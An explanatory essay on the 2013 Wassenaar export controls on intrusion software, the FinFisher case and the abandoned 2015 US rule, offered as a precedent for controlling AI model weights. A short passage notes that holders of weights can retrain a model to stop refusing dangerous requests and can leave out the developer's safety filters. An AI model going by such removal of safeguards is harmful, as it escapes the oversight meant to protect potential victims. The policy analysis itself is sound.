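# The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software as a precedent for controlling AI model weights

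## How export controls work, and what the Wassenaar Arrangement is

An export control is a law that requires exporters to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree by consensus which arms and dual-use items (those with both civilian and military or security uses) their national laws should cover. In December 2013 the group added to its list software for breaking into devices, which it called intrusion software, and systems for searching the traffic of large internet networks. The wording also covered a lot of defensive security work. The United States abandoned its first attempt to apply the wording, and the group rewrote it in 2017.

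Since 2025 the United States and China have each drawn up controls on AI models, some of which can now attack computers with little human help. The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software, first agreed in 2013, are the main case of a large group of states controlling software because of what it can do to other people's computers. They are therefore the natural precedent for a shared control on such models.

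### From CoCom to Wassenaar

The Arrangement replaced a Cold War body, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which existed from 1950 to 31 March 1994. CoCom's 17 members were the NATO states of the time except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. According to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, they used CoCom to keep militarily useful items from communist states.

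After the Cold War ended, CoCom's members agreed in November 1993 to replace it with a broader arrangement. By September 1995 Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia had joined the talks, so some of the countries CoCom had targeted helped to found its successor. The negotiators reached agreement that December in Wassenaar, a suburb of The Hague. Thirty-three states agreed on the founding text, the Initial Elements, in July 1996, and the new control lists applied from 1 November.

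The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page now lists 42 participating states. They include Russia and India, which was the last to join, in December 2017. China and Israel are not members, so they have no obligation to follow what the members agree in Vienna, where the group has a small secretariat.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) reprint the 2014 wording of the Initial Elements, which state that the aim is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods and to keep such items from building up military capabilities that threaten regional or international security. Unlike CoCom, the group has no declared adversary. Human rights come up in a separate, non-binding paper of questions that officials may ask about exports of conventional weapons. Software that police use to read a dissident's phone was therefore never an obvious fit for the arrangement.

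### Consensus, and what it leaves out

The Initial Elements require consensus for every decision, including the admission of new members. The Arms Control Association, a US policy group, points out that one state can block a new list entry or a change to an old one. The plenary makes the decisions and normally meets once a year, in December, after an Experts Group has reviewed proposed changes to the lists. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates that adding a new technology can take up to three years.

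Wassenaar's founding text requires consensus and makes no exception for the control lists, so any member can veto a revision to them. NTI nonetheless lists "the absence of a veto" over list revisions among the differences from CoCom. CoCom members could also block one another's individual sales, whereas under Wassenaar each government can license an export even if the others object.

The Initial Elements set criteria for joining but contain no procedure for expelling a member. Adding one would require consensus, so the state facing expulsion could block it. A US Commerce Department official quoted in Inside U.S. Trade's *BIS considering ‘what comes next’ for multilateral export control regimes* also said that the Arrangement has no mechanism for removing members. This is a current problem because Russia and Ukraine are both members and Russia has reportedly blocked controls on emerging technologies.

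SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the lists and guidelines of export control regimes like Wassenaar as politically rather than legally binding, and NTI notes that Wassenaar has no formal mechanism for enforcing compliance. Members undertake to control everything on the lists, but in a footnote to the 2014 text, Russia and Ukraine said they view the dual-use list as "a reference list" to help them select items. France also subscribed to this footnote until 2009.

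### From Vienna to a licence

For example, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), the members updated the entries for industrial lasers, which car makers and shipyards use, at their plenary of 3–4 December 2025. The update did not by itself change the rules for a laser maker in Germany, because German exporters must follow EU and German law.

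The European Commission turns such decisions into law by replacing Annex I of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, the common control list for all member states. It does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects within two months. Either can extend that period by another two months. The latest version took effect on 20 November 2026. It raised the general threshold for single-mode continuous-wave lasers in one infrared band from 1 to 2 kilowatts, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The article traces this change to regime lists dated between September 2025 and April 2026, which suggests it was agreed at the December plenary.

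Suppose the German firm sells a 1.8-kilowatt model in that band, with a spectrum broad enough to avoid the stricter limits on narrow-band lasers. It would have needed a licence to ship the laser to Brazil in October 2026, but not in December. The change took effect almost a year after the meeting in Vienna, even though it was a relaxation to which few exporters would object.

If the laser had stayed on the list, the firm would have applied to its national licensing office, because the EU writes the list but member states decide the applications. Officials consider who the buyer is, how the buyer intends to use the item and whether it might end up with somebody else. They can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. Controlling an item therefore means requiring permission to export it, but often the exporter needs no individual decision. A standing EU authorisation covers exports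 of most listed items to Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Each state copies the Wassenaar entries into its own control list. Entry 1.C.10, for high-performance fibres, appears as 1-1.C.10 in Global Affairs Canada's *A Guide to Canada's Export Control List* (2024), which repeats the Wassenaar wording nearly line for line. In the United States the same entry is 1C010, an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The US list is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers.

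Members tell the group when they refuse an export. For the more sensitive dual-use items, a state that approves a sale essentially identical to one that another member refused in the previous three years must notify all the other members within 60 days. The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text lets members see when one of them undercuts another's refusal, but it does not require them to follow that refusal.

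### What a list entry covers

The dual-use list has nine categories, from special materials to aerospace, with computers in Category 4. Within each category, sections A, B and C cover equipment, production machinery and materials, section D covers software, and section E covers technology. "Technology" here means only the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, whether as blueprints and manuals or as training and advice. A machine, the program that runs it and the know-how for building it can therefore fall under three separate entries.

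The Wassenaar list controls technology only where it is "required" for a listed item. The list defines "required" technology as only the know-how that is peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance. For example, the list covers carbon fibre above certain levels of stiffness and strength. The furnace settings that take a fibre past those levels are required technology, but the factory's instructions for winding finished fibre onto spools are not. Under the General Technology Note at the front of the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022), the settings stay under control even if the firm also uses them for a weaker, unlisted fibre.

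The other test is "specially designed", which recurs throughout the list. One entry covers machines "specially designed" for making aircraft parts out of composite materials, and it is usually read to exclude general-purpose machines that could be adapted to the same work. Defined terms appear in quotation marks in the list, but this phrase does not, so each state interprets it for itself. The US regulations define it in two steps. The first covers an item if its development gave it the properties responsible for the controlled performance, or if it is a part for use in a listed item. The second releases some of these items, including parts equivalent to ones already in production for an unlisted product, such as a bolt that fits both a missile and a tractor.

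A catch-all control can require a licence for an item that is not on a control list, because of who is buying it or what it will be used for. The Wassenaar version, from 2003, covers unlisted dual-use items bound for a destination under an arms embargo. If the authorities tell the exporter that the items may be for a military end use, the exporter needs authorisation. An exporter who already knows of such a use must report it, and the authorities then decide whether to require a licence. Each state writes its own definition of "military end use", and states may add further controls for other reasons of public policy. A government can apply a catch-all control without asking the other 41 participating states, which makes these controls attractive whenever a list is slow to change.

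The lists do not cover basic scientific research or software and technology "in the public domain", meaning available without restrictions on its further distribution. (A copyright notice does not count as a restriction.) The General Software Note also exempts programs on open retail sale that the buyer can install without much help from the supplier, but this exemption does not cover encryption products. Under the public-domain exclusion, a program that needs a licence while its author keeps it private stops needing one when the author posts it for everybody, even though hostile governments can then download it. The exclusion exists partly out of respect for open research and partly because no licensing office can recall what anyone can download.

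### Why a file is harder to control than a crate

Physical goods leave a country through a port or airport, with declared contents and a named recipient, and customs officers can open the shipment. The seller no longer has the goods once they are shipped. A file can be sent from a desk without passing through customs, and the sender keeps the original. The recipient can then make more copies for free.

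It can be unclear when an export happens. An engineer in Vienna may save a controlled design to a server in Ireland, from which a colleague travelling in Dubai opens it. The export could be the upload, the download or the grant of the password, and legal systems differ on which. In 2006 the Wassenaar members agreed best practices for these "intangible transfers", including that each state should define in law what counts as such an export and when it occurs. Most of the remaining advice is that firms and universities should keep records of what they sent and to whom, and that authorities should inspect those records, monitor suspected offenders and punish violations. Enforcement therefore relies more on company records than on border checks, and it works best on companies that intend to comply.

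Export controls can also apply when nothing crosses a border. Under the US deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. If a California firm shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer in its office, it needs the same licence it would need to send the code to India. Few other Wassenaar members go this far. For a software or AI company with international staff, the rule can matter more than controls on shipments, because it affects hiring and which files each employee may open.

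### Model weights and remote access

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and afterwards they determine what it does. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Training may have cost a great deal of money and occupied a data centre for months, but the weights can be copied like any other file.

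There are two ways to use such a model. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, though the largest models need at least a rack of specialised chips. They can also retrain it, including to stop it refusing dangerous requests, without the developer seeing any of this. With remote access, the user sends requests over the internet to the developer's machines and gets answers back without receiving the weights. The developer can then keep logs, filter requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and sells access.

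For export purposes, sending model weights abroad looks like exporting software or technology, while providing remote access looks more like selling a service. How the tests above apply to either is unsettled. In practice, a developer can cut off remote access the day it learns of misuse, but neither the developer nor its government can recall weights already sent.

A "cyber-capable" model can do much of the work of a computer attack by itself, including finding a flaw, writing the code that exploits it and moving through the victim's network. Evaluators measure how capable a model is by putting it in a simulated network and counting how often it succeeds.

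The test result depends on whether the developer's filters, which screen requests for dangerous use, are switched on. Requests from customers who use the model over the internet pass through these filters, but anyone running a copy of the weights could leave them out. A score measured without filters is therefore more relevant to a control on the weights.

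## The 2013 controls on intrusion software and internet surveillance systems

In the early 2010s evidence accumulated that European companies were selling surveillance systems to governments that used them against their critics. The French company Amesys had supplied its Eagle interception system to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya. The Gamma Group's FinFisher spyware was found in several countries with poor human rights records. In Bahrain its operators allegedly targeted 77 computers, some of them belonging to human rights lawyers, activists and politicians. According to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), the Libyan case led the French government to back a control on monitoring centres, while Britain steered the control on spyware through the negotiations. According to Silicon UK's *Privacy Pros Delight At International Surveillance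 Malware Pact*, the British proposal was titled "Advanced Persistent Threat Software and related equipment (offensive cyber tools)" and the French one "IP network surveillance systems".

Britain had already restricted FinFisher in 2012, but reportedly only because the product used encryption, which was on the control list. The new entries would let governments control such products for what they did to people's computers and communications. The public case for the controls rested mostly on human rights, but also on security. Marietje Schaake, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, warned in a statement quoted by Pete Guest of the news site SciDev.Net that buyers could use exported systems against Europe for cyber attacks or corporate espionage. Privacy International's *International body moving to restrict export of surveillance systems* cites a Financial Times report that intelligence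 agencies were particularly concerned about deep packet inspection, which means reading the contents of internet traffic as it passes and not just the addresses.

The member states agreed to both proposals in December 2013. Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013) lists the new entries among dozens of routine revisions. One of these raises the threshold for controlled computers from 3 to 8 weighted teraflops, a measure of calculating speed. An exporter can check a computer against that number, but there is no equivalent number for intrusion software because its definition depends on how a program behaves. In *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) complain that the members held little public debate before making the change, so most security researchers first saw the wording after all the governments had agreed to it.

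### What counts as intrusion software

To count as intrusion software, a program must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by "monitoring tools" or to defeat "protective countermeasures" on a computer or other network-capable device, including phones and smart meters. It must also extract or alter data on the system, or divert another program from its standard execution path so that the other program runs instructions supplied from outside, or both.

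Monitoring tools include antivirus programs, firewalls and intrusion detection systems. The text gives three examples of protective countermeasures, all now common. Data execution prevention stops a processor from running code in memory that should hold only data. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) randomises where the parts of a program sit in memory, so that an attacker cannot predict their locations. Sandboxing confines a program, such as the part of a browser that displays web pages, to a small share of the computer's resources.

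Commercial spyware for police forces easily meets these requirements. *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, Collin Anderson's paper for the digital-rights organisation Access, examines leaked manuals and price lists from FinFisher and its Italian competitor Hacking Team. Both firms appear to have produced regular reports on which antivirus products could detect their spyware. Hacking Team's spyware could also stop transmitting when it detected that someone was recording the device's outgoing traffic.

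A note removes some software from the definition by name:

- debuggers, tools for software reverse engineering, and hypervisors (programs that run several virtual computers on one machine);
- digital rights management software, which restricts copying of films, music and games;
- software that manufacturers, administrators or users install to track or recover their own devices.

Ruohonen and Kimppa take the exclusion of digital rights management as a sign that the drafters listened to at least some commercial interests. The note does not exclude security research software in general.

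### Controlling the tools and not the malware

The member states defined intrusion software but put only related items, not the software itself, on the control list. Entry 4.A.5 covers systems, equipment and components specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. Entry 4.D.4 covers software specially designed or modified for the same purposes. Entry 4.E.1.c covers technology, meaning specific know-how, for developing intrusion software.

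FinFisher's catalogue shows what the drafters had in mind. The spyware on the target's phone or laptop, FinSpy, is intrusion software. The customer's staff create and configure copies of it with a console, confusingly named FinSpy Agent, which falls under 4.D.4. They can deliver it with FinFly ISP, which falls under 4.A.5. This is a machine at an internet provider that inserts the spyware into files while people download them. A server called FinSpy Master collects the stolen data, and other programs disguise where the data is going. All of these products need a licence except FinSpy itself.

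British officials gave Privacy International two reasons for leaving the malware itself uncontrolled. Researchers and antivirus companies routinely send each other malware samples, and a control would have obstructed them. It could also have made an exporter of anyone who crossed a border with an infected phone. The choice was also practical, because spyware of this kind is of little use without its servers and substantial help from the seller. In 2010, for example, Gamma and a partner firm, Dreamlab, negotiated the installation of FinFly ISP for a customer in Oman, with 45 billable days of work from Dreamlab alone. Anderson argues that this dependence makes diversion to another buyer less likely than with most controlled goods, because the seller stays in touch with the customer.

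The know-how entry departs from this pattern by extending beyond the consoles and servers to the knowledge needed to make intrusion software itself. Most Wassenaar entries on technology cover the development, production or use of an item, while this one covers only development. But the Arrangement defines development as everything before serial production, including design research and the testing of prototypes. So a researcher could email a piece of malware to a colleague abroad without a licence, yet might need one to send unpublished notes on how to write it. This entry caused most of the later problems for research.

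As elsewhere on the list, one general entry also covers software for developing or producing the controlled tools, and another covers technology for developing, producing or using them. The usual exemptions apply to basic scientific research, anything in the public domain and software on open retail sale.

### Classifying five items

The table applies the 2013 wording to five things that a security company might send abroad.

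| Item | Is it intrusion software? | Entry that might cover it | Does it need a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spyware command server | No, it directs intrusion software | 4.D.4, or 4.A.5 if sold as a machine | Yes |
| Penetration-testing framework | Its contents may be | 4.D.4 | No if anyone can download it; arguably yes if the seller restricts access |
| Proof-of-concept exploit | Often, on a literal reading | None for the code | No |
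| Private bug report | No, it is information | 4.E.1.c | Disputed if it explains how to exploit the flaw |
| Debugger | No, the note excludes it | 4.D.4, if specially designed to generate intrusion software | No |

The command server is the easy case because its makers built it to communicate with intrusion software and it has no other use. The retail exemption does not apply, because FinFisher and Hacking Team sold only to governments and provided extensive support, which in FinFisher's case could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. BlackShades, a spying program sold online for $40, qualifies for the exemption on Anderson's reading, even though state-affiliated hackers have used it against dissidents.

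A penetration tester breaks into a client's network, with permission, to find the weak points before a criminal does. Metasploit, a widely used open-source framework for this work, contains a collection of exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) and tools for launching them. Its functions are close to the wording of 4.D.4, but it needs no licence because anyone can download it. A competitor that sold a similar product only to vetted customers, to keep it away from criminals, would qualify for neither exemption, because the product would be neither in the public domain nor on unrestricted retail sale. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* described the treatment of large penetration-testing vendors as an open question. In *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the US Bureau of Industry and Security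 took the position that the entries did include penetration-testing products that use intrusion software.

A proof-of-concept exploit is a small program that shows a flaw to be real. Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, said in Engadget's *Weaponizing code* (2015) that a researcher cannot claim a vulnerability exists without one, just as a physicist cannot claim a phenomenon without an experiment. An exploit that breaks out of a browser's sandbox and then runs the researcher's instructions fits the definition of intrusion software almost word for word, but it needs no licence because no entry covers intrusion software itself. Anderson also concludes that no licence is needed, but he argues that a standalone exploit is not intrusion software at all, because exploitation is only one method some intrusion software uses to get past a device's protections.

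The status of the bug report depends on which of these readings is right. Suppose a researcher in Berlin emails a phone maker in California to describe a flaw, how to trigger it and how to get round ASLR. If the resulting exploit would be intrusion software, the email contains technology for developing intrusion software, and 4.E.1.c could apply. If Anderson is right, 4.E.1.c could not apply. The public-domain exclusion doesn't help, because researchers usually keep such reports secret until the maker has fixed the flaw. British officials told Privacy International that nobody needed a licence to report a vulnerability, but that was their interpretation. The 2013 text contained no such exemption, and the members added one for vulnerability disclosure and incident response only in a later amendment.

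A debugger lets a programmer pause a running program, inspect its memory and change what it does next. The note excludes debuggers from the definition of intrusion software, but intrusion software itself was not controlled. The exclusion does not mention the tools that generate intrusion software, and researchers do use debuggers to build exploits. An ordinary debugger falls outside 4.D.4 because it was not specially designed to generate intrusion software. The same is true of fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until it crashes. The note does not name fuzzers, but British officials and Anderson both considered them outside the controls.

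### The objection from software engineering

Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) published the most detailed technical criticism, *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*. They argue that the drafters mistook common techniques for signs of bad intent. Programmers routinely divert programs from their standard execution path. One method is hooking, which means inserting your own code at a point where another program will run it. Detours, a software library from Microsoft, does this by rewriting functions in memory. Developers use it for debugging, monitoring and security patches, and malware authors use it too. BlackIce, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by altering the execution path of the operating system. The Internet Governance Project, an academic policy group, quotes BlackIce's creator, Rob Graham, as saying that the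 new controls came close to "outlawing security research".

Bratus and colleagues give little weight to the evasion requirement, so some of their examples are weaker than others. Browser add-ons change what a browser does, and they count more than ten thousand for Firefox alone, but developers do not normally design add-ons to hide from antivirus software or defeat a sandbox. It is also doubtful that Microsoft specially designed Detours to defeat anything. Hot-patching is a better example. Operators of servers that must never stop sometimes repair a program while it is running, using software that scans memory to find the addresses that ASLR has shuffled. This software literally defeats a protective countermeasure and changes the program's execution path, for the sake of security. Jailbreaking, by which phone owners remove the manufacturer's restrictions, also meets both requirements.

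Bratus and colleagues argue that the note excluding debuggers and similar products does not solve this, because it names finished products while the definition describes operations from which programmers build many products. A debugger, for example, contains a module that interrupts other programs and diverts them. They think a reasonable judge might decide that an improved version of that module, published without the debugger's display and menus, is not a debugger.

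They also reject the idea that the two-step structure protects research. In their account, software improves when programmers move work from individual programs into the tools that produce programs. People first wrote exploits by hand, then began to generate them with libraries and compilers, and automatic exploit generation moves still more of the work into tools. Ordinary program verification tries to prove that a program is safe, while an exploit generator searches for a path through the program by which an attacker could take control. The resulting exploit proves that the flaw is dangerous, so developers facing hundreds of bugs can tell which to fix first.

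Under the 2013 text, however, an exploit needs no licence, but a program built to write exploits does on a plain reading, because it is software specially designed for the generation of intrusion software. Publishing an academic prototype would exempt it from the controls, but not the commercial version that a start-up might build from it. I find no good answer to this point in the drafters' replies, which mostly concern exploits and bug reports.

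The question now extends to AI models, because some can write exploits, although it would be hard to call a model trained for general use "specially designed" for that.

Bratus and colleagues proposed that the controls cover "exfiltration software" instead of intrusion software. They defined it as software designed to send out data it did not create, without the informed permission of the data's creator or the computer's user or administrator. They reasoned that surveillance cannot work unless the stolen data reaches the person spying. The change would have covered FinSpy but not exploits, hot-patching or jailbreaks. It would also have excluded malware that only destroys data, which the phrase "offensive cyber tools" in the British title seems to include.

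Ruohonen and Kimppa found the definition too narrow in some places as well as too broad in others. Many attacks exploit a mistake in a program's logic without running any outside instructions. For example, a website might show any customer's invoices to a visitor who changes a number in the page's address. Ruohonen and Kimppa recommend that export controls use the established vocabulary of computer science, which did not include "intrusion software". IFEX, a free-expression network, notes that the term echoes FinFisher's marketing, which advertised "offensive IT intrusion".

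### The replies from drafters and human rights groups

The drafters mainly replied that critics had overlooked the words "specially designed". Officials told Privacy International that the controls did not cover an undisclosed exploit, because being useful for intrusion was not enough. They said the same of jailbreaking software and of Nessus, a commercial scanner that looks for known flaws. Negotiators also told critics writing on the law and policy site Just Security that they had meant to curb trade in the systems that spread and run intrusion software, not in the exploits that researchers use.

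This reply depends on a phrase that the Wassenaar list does not define. In Britain an exporter could ask the authorities for a ruling, and they would consider the product's original design purpose. Authorities elsewhere might reach a different answer. Vupen, a French company that sold exploits to governments, publicly maintained that the new rules covered all exploits and trojans, the opposite of how the negotiators read them. Privacy International wrote to the company several times asking for its reasons and received none.

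Anderson's defence was more practical. None of the FinFisher or Hacking Team products he examined had any conceivable use in strengthening a network's security, so he thought licensing officers should have little trouble telling them from testing tools. He urged governments not to stretch the entries to cover exploits or the sale of vulnerabilities. He also advised officers to look beyond technical features to a product's advertising, its customers and whether it worked only with a particular spyware package. This is sensible advice for an official, but it means judging a product by its purpose, which the definition was supposed to make unnecessary. *The Wassenaar Arrangement’s intent fallacy* (Bratus, 2015) argues that describing a technology by its intrinsic features, without regard to intent, does not work for software in general.

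Researchers had historical reasons to distrust assurances about how officials would interpret broadly worded controls. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition, and from 1993 to 1996 the FBI investigated Phil Zimmermann, the author of the encryption program PGP, for exporting it without a licence. Ruohonen and Kimppa compare the two disputes and find in both confusion about how the rules would work and a shortage of technical experts in the drafting. Human rights campaigners had almost all opposed controls on encryption, but they split over intrusion software. Access, Reporters Without Borders and other groups joined Anderson (2014) in *Recommendations for the Implementation of the 2013 Wassenaar Arrangement Changes*, which applauded the US government for acting against the spread of surveillance technology. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights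 group, sided with the security industry. Even so, the joint comments that EFF (2015) published set out the evidence of abuse and suggested ways to narrow the rules, so the two camps disagreed more about the wording than about the aim.

### Why the surveillance entry drew less protest

Entry 5.A.1.j, which grew out of the French proposal, covers a system only if it does all of the following on a "carrier class" internet network, such as a national backbone:

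- analyse traffic at the application layer, where the content of emails, calls and web pages is found;
- extract selected content and metadata (information about a message, such as its sender and time);
- index what it has extracted.

The system must also be specially designed both to search the results by "hard selectors", such as a person's name, email address or phone number, and to map the relationships of an individual or group. The entry covers only systems that have all of these functions, and it excludes equipment specially designed for marketing or for managing the quality of a network's service.

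Few products do all this. Privacy International, which called the American version of this entry "non-problematic", reports a US government estimate that only five or six systems would need a licence. The systems are large and expensive, and their makers sell them mainly to governments and telecommunications companies. Researchers don't write them to prove a point or email parts of them to colleagues. Advertisers and network operators use similar equipment, but the entry had exclusions for them. Anderson suspects that governments kept the entry narrow because they hesitated to burden makers of network equipment, who faced plenty of competition from countries outside Wassenaar.

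Because the entry was so precise, it did not cover most of the equipment involved in the original scandals. An Italian company, Area, had contracted to build a monitoring system for Syria using traffic probes from the French firm Qosmos and storage software from Utimaco, a subsidiary of the security company Sophos. Anderson concludes that the entry would probably cover only Area's own analysis program, MCR Studio, which found direct and indirect relationships between people. It is unclear whether the entry would have covered the installation at all without that program. The entry does not cover the filtering equipment from the US company Blue Coat that was also found in Syria, because that equipment does not map relationships.

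The main uncertainty was what "carrier class IP network" meant. Clif Burns (2013), an export lawyer, expected member states to define it differently. Anderson points out that Syria had pooled Blue Coat devices meant for smaller networks to cover a larger one, and that governments were moving interception from national gateways closer to the user. He therefore wanted the term to include the networks of ordinary internet providers. A narrower reading would have let exporters avoid the control by selling the same capability in smaller pieces.

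## The 2015 US proposal and why it was abandoned

The EU added the 2013 entries to its common control list at the end of 2014. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was responsible for writing them into law. It published a draft rule on 20 May 2015 and accepted public comments until 20 July. BIS asked for comments because, as it admitted in the notice, it did not know what impact the rule would have. The law did not require it to do so, because rules on military and foreign affairs are exempt from the usual procedure.

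### What BIS proposed

BIS called the products and know-how under the new entries "cybersecurity items". Exporters would have needed a licence to send one to any country except Canada. The same requirement would have applied to sending an item from one foreign country to another, or transferring it to a new user within the same country.

US export rules contain many licence exceptions, which let exporters ship without applying for a licence. BIS proposed closing almost all of them to cybersecurity items, leaving only the exception for exports to the US government or on its behalf. The closed exceptions would have included the one for close allies and the one for encryption products, which covered much existing security software. BIS expected to issue broad licences for certain customers and destinations to make up for the lost encryption exception, but it did not include them in the draft.

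Applicants would have had to describe what the product did, which outside components it used and how its makers had kept rootkit and zero-day functions out of it. They would also have had to provide the relevant source code on request. BIS did not define "rootkit" or "zero-day". The law firm Wiley Rein told its clients in *Commerce Department Proposes Expansive New Rule on Cybersecurity Items* (2015) that a rootkit hides programs and gives its user privileged access to a computer, and that a zero-day exploit uses a flaw before the product's maker learns of it.

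BIS would have looked favourably on applications to sell to US companies and their subsidiaries outside a list of countries of concern, to contractual partners in about three dozen friendly states, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would have decided other applications case by case, taking human rights into account. But it would by default have refused applications for any item that had or supported rootkit or zero-day capabilities.

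The draft contained no special terms for deemed exports, so the ordinary US rule would have applied to foreign staff in American offices, except Canadians. BIS confirmed that it had made no exception for transfers within a company. It asked commenters how many deemed export applications they expected to file.

BIS estimated the burden at 58 minutes per application, its existing figure for the standard form. BIS assumed that the extra technical questions would require nothing beyond what applicants usually submit. It had no estimate of how many applications there would be.

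### Where the draft went beyond the Wassenaar text

The US draft departed most clearly from Wassenaar in its treatment of software sold openly at retail. The Wassenaar list exempts such software, including software covered by the new entries. BIS removed the exemption for cybersecurity software, explaining that this matched the existing treatment of encryption products. EFF pointed out that a tool for jailbreaking phones might be exempt under Wassenaar but still need a licence under the US draft.

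Collin Anderson and five organisations set out the objection more fully in their joint *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce* (2015). They argued that because many spyware makers were outside the United States, a restriction that only Washington applied would burden American companies and researchers without doing much for human rights. They added that not every security tool contains encryption, and that in those that do, it is usually incidental. However, the US draft would have controlled BlackShades, a $40 spying program that the retail exemption left uncontrolled on Anderson's own reading of the Wassenaar text. BIS did not make this argument in the notice.

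The presumption of denial was also an American addition. It did not contradict the Wassenaar text, which leaves licensing decisions to each member, but it introduced two terms that the other members had not agreed to and that security professionals use in different ways. BIS also wrote that controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". The Wassenaar entry is narrower, covering technology required for developing intrusion software. BIS's wording alarmed researchers, and the agency spent much of the comment period qualifying it.

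### Following one bug report

BIS published answers to common questions before the comment period closed. Sergey Bratus reproduced many of them, with objections, in his comment (Bratus 2015). The answers can be used to trace how the draft would have applied to a single case. Suppose a security consultant in Boston finds a previously unknown flaw in a router made by a South Korean company.

1. She feeds the router malformed input, takes its software apart and works out what causes the flaw. She needs no licence, because she has not transferred anything. BIS also excluded information on how to find, test and explain a flaw.
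2. She asks a colleague from India, who works in the same office, to help her build an exploit that works every time despite the router's protections. BIS counted technical data for an exploit that can "reliably and predictably defeat protective countermeasures" as controlled technology. Sharing it with him is a deemed export to India, so she needs a licence first.
3. She emails the exploit to the manufacturer. She needs no licence for the code, because the entries do not cover intrusion software itself.
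4. She attaches a write-up. The pages on the flaw and its cause are free of control. The pages on how the exploit reliably gets past the protections may need a licence, because BIS said that development information accompanying an exploit might fall under the technology entry.
5. She and the manufacturer agree that she will publish everything once a fix is out. The need for a licence in step 4 disappears, because BIS did not regulate information sent to a manufacturer on the understanding that it would become public. If the manufacturer wants the details to stay secret, she is back to needing one.
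6. The manufacturer asks for the program she wrote to generate variations of the exploit, so that it can test its other routers. This is software for generating intrusion software, and she needs a licence to send it. BIS might also presume a refusal, depending on whether the flaw still counts as a zero-day. Some professionals use the word for any flaw that nobody has made public, and others for any flaw that nobody has fixed.

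A researcher who reported a flaw and published it after the fix, as is common practice, would mostly have avoided the licence requirement for the report. The problem was flaws that are never published. EFF noted that manufacturers often fix a flaw without disclosing it, or disclose only part of it. Bratus gave the example of industrial control systems, whose owners may be unable to install a fix for technical reasons and so need the details kept secret. Secrecy protects users in these cases, but it would have triggered the licence requirement.

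BIS's reassurance that researchers could submit exploit code was also less useful than it sounded. Bratus argued that manufacturers who receive an exploit without an explanation have to rediscover what the researcher already knows, and sometimes block only that exploit without fixing the underlying flaw. EFF could not see how anyone could submit a working exploit without also conveying how to prepare it for delivery, which BIS controlled.

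Step 2 would often have gone differently at a university, because US rules exempt fundamental research intended for publication. But Bratus's group at Dartmouth did much of its work under nondisclosure agreements. This included research on the security of smart electricity grids, for which manufacturers would not otherwise have provided the devices. Many of his graduate students were foreign nationals.

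### What the commenters argued

The Bureau of Industry and Security received 264 comments from technology companies, trade associations, individual researchers, rights groups and others. The notice of a later congressional hearing, published as the Benton Institute's *Wassenaar*, described the comments as overwhelmingly opposed to the proposal.

Google's lawyers and security staff expected the draft to require thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. Martin and Willis (2015), summarising the company's comments, explained that its engineers discuss flaws across borders by email, in bug trackers, in code reviews and in person, and that any of these exchanges might contain controlled information. At BIS's estimate of 58 minutes per application, 10,000 applications would take about 9,700 hours, roughly a year's work for five people, not counting the wait for decisions. The licence count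 is Google's own estimate and assumes a broad reading of the rule. BIS had said that information about a flaw and its causes would not be controlled, but Google did not trust that this would always hold.

Google asked for a standing exception for anyone reporting a flaw to a manufacturer, and for freedom to share information with its own engineers wherever they worked. It also argued that only the Wassenaar members could correct the scope of the controls, and it wanted them to do so at their meeting that December.

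Security companies worried that the rule would restrict tools as well as conversations. In a passage included in Bratus's comment, Iván Arce, a co-founder of Core Security Technologies, which sold penetration-testing software, described a typical problem. A US company's foreign subsidiary wants to know whether a newly disclosed flaw affects any of the 3,000 devices on its network. Headquarters owns Canvas, a commercial testing tool, but cannot send it abroad without a licence. Arce thought this could take from days to several weeks, during which attackers would be using the flaw. Headquarters could run the test remotely, but would probably have to weaken the subsidiary's defences to let the traffic through. Under the draft, BIS would have viewed this application favourably for most countries, so the company would probably have got its licence, but in incident response a week's delay can be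 as bad as a refusal.

BIS had said that it knew of no defensive products that the draft would catch apart from penetration-testing tools. Bratus named several, including malware sandboxes, the closed environments in which antivirus companies run captured malware to watch what it does. These are specially designed to operate intrusion software, so the phrase "specially designed", on which officials relied to exclude innocent products, would not have excluded them. He also mentioned paid training courses, where conference speakers spend several days teaching what they cannot fit into an hour's talk. The publication exclusion would not have covered the course materials, because the speakers do not usually publish them.

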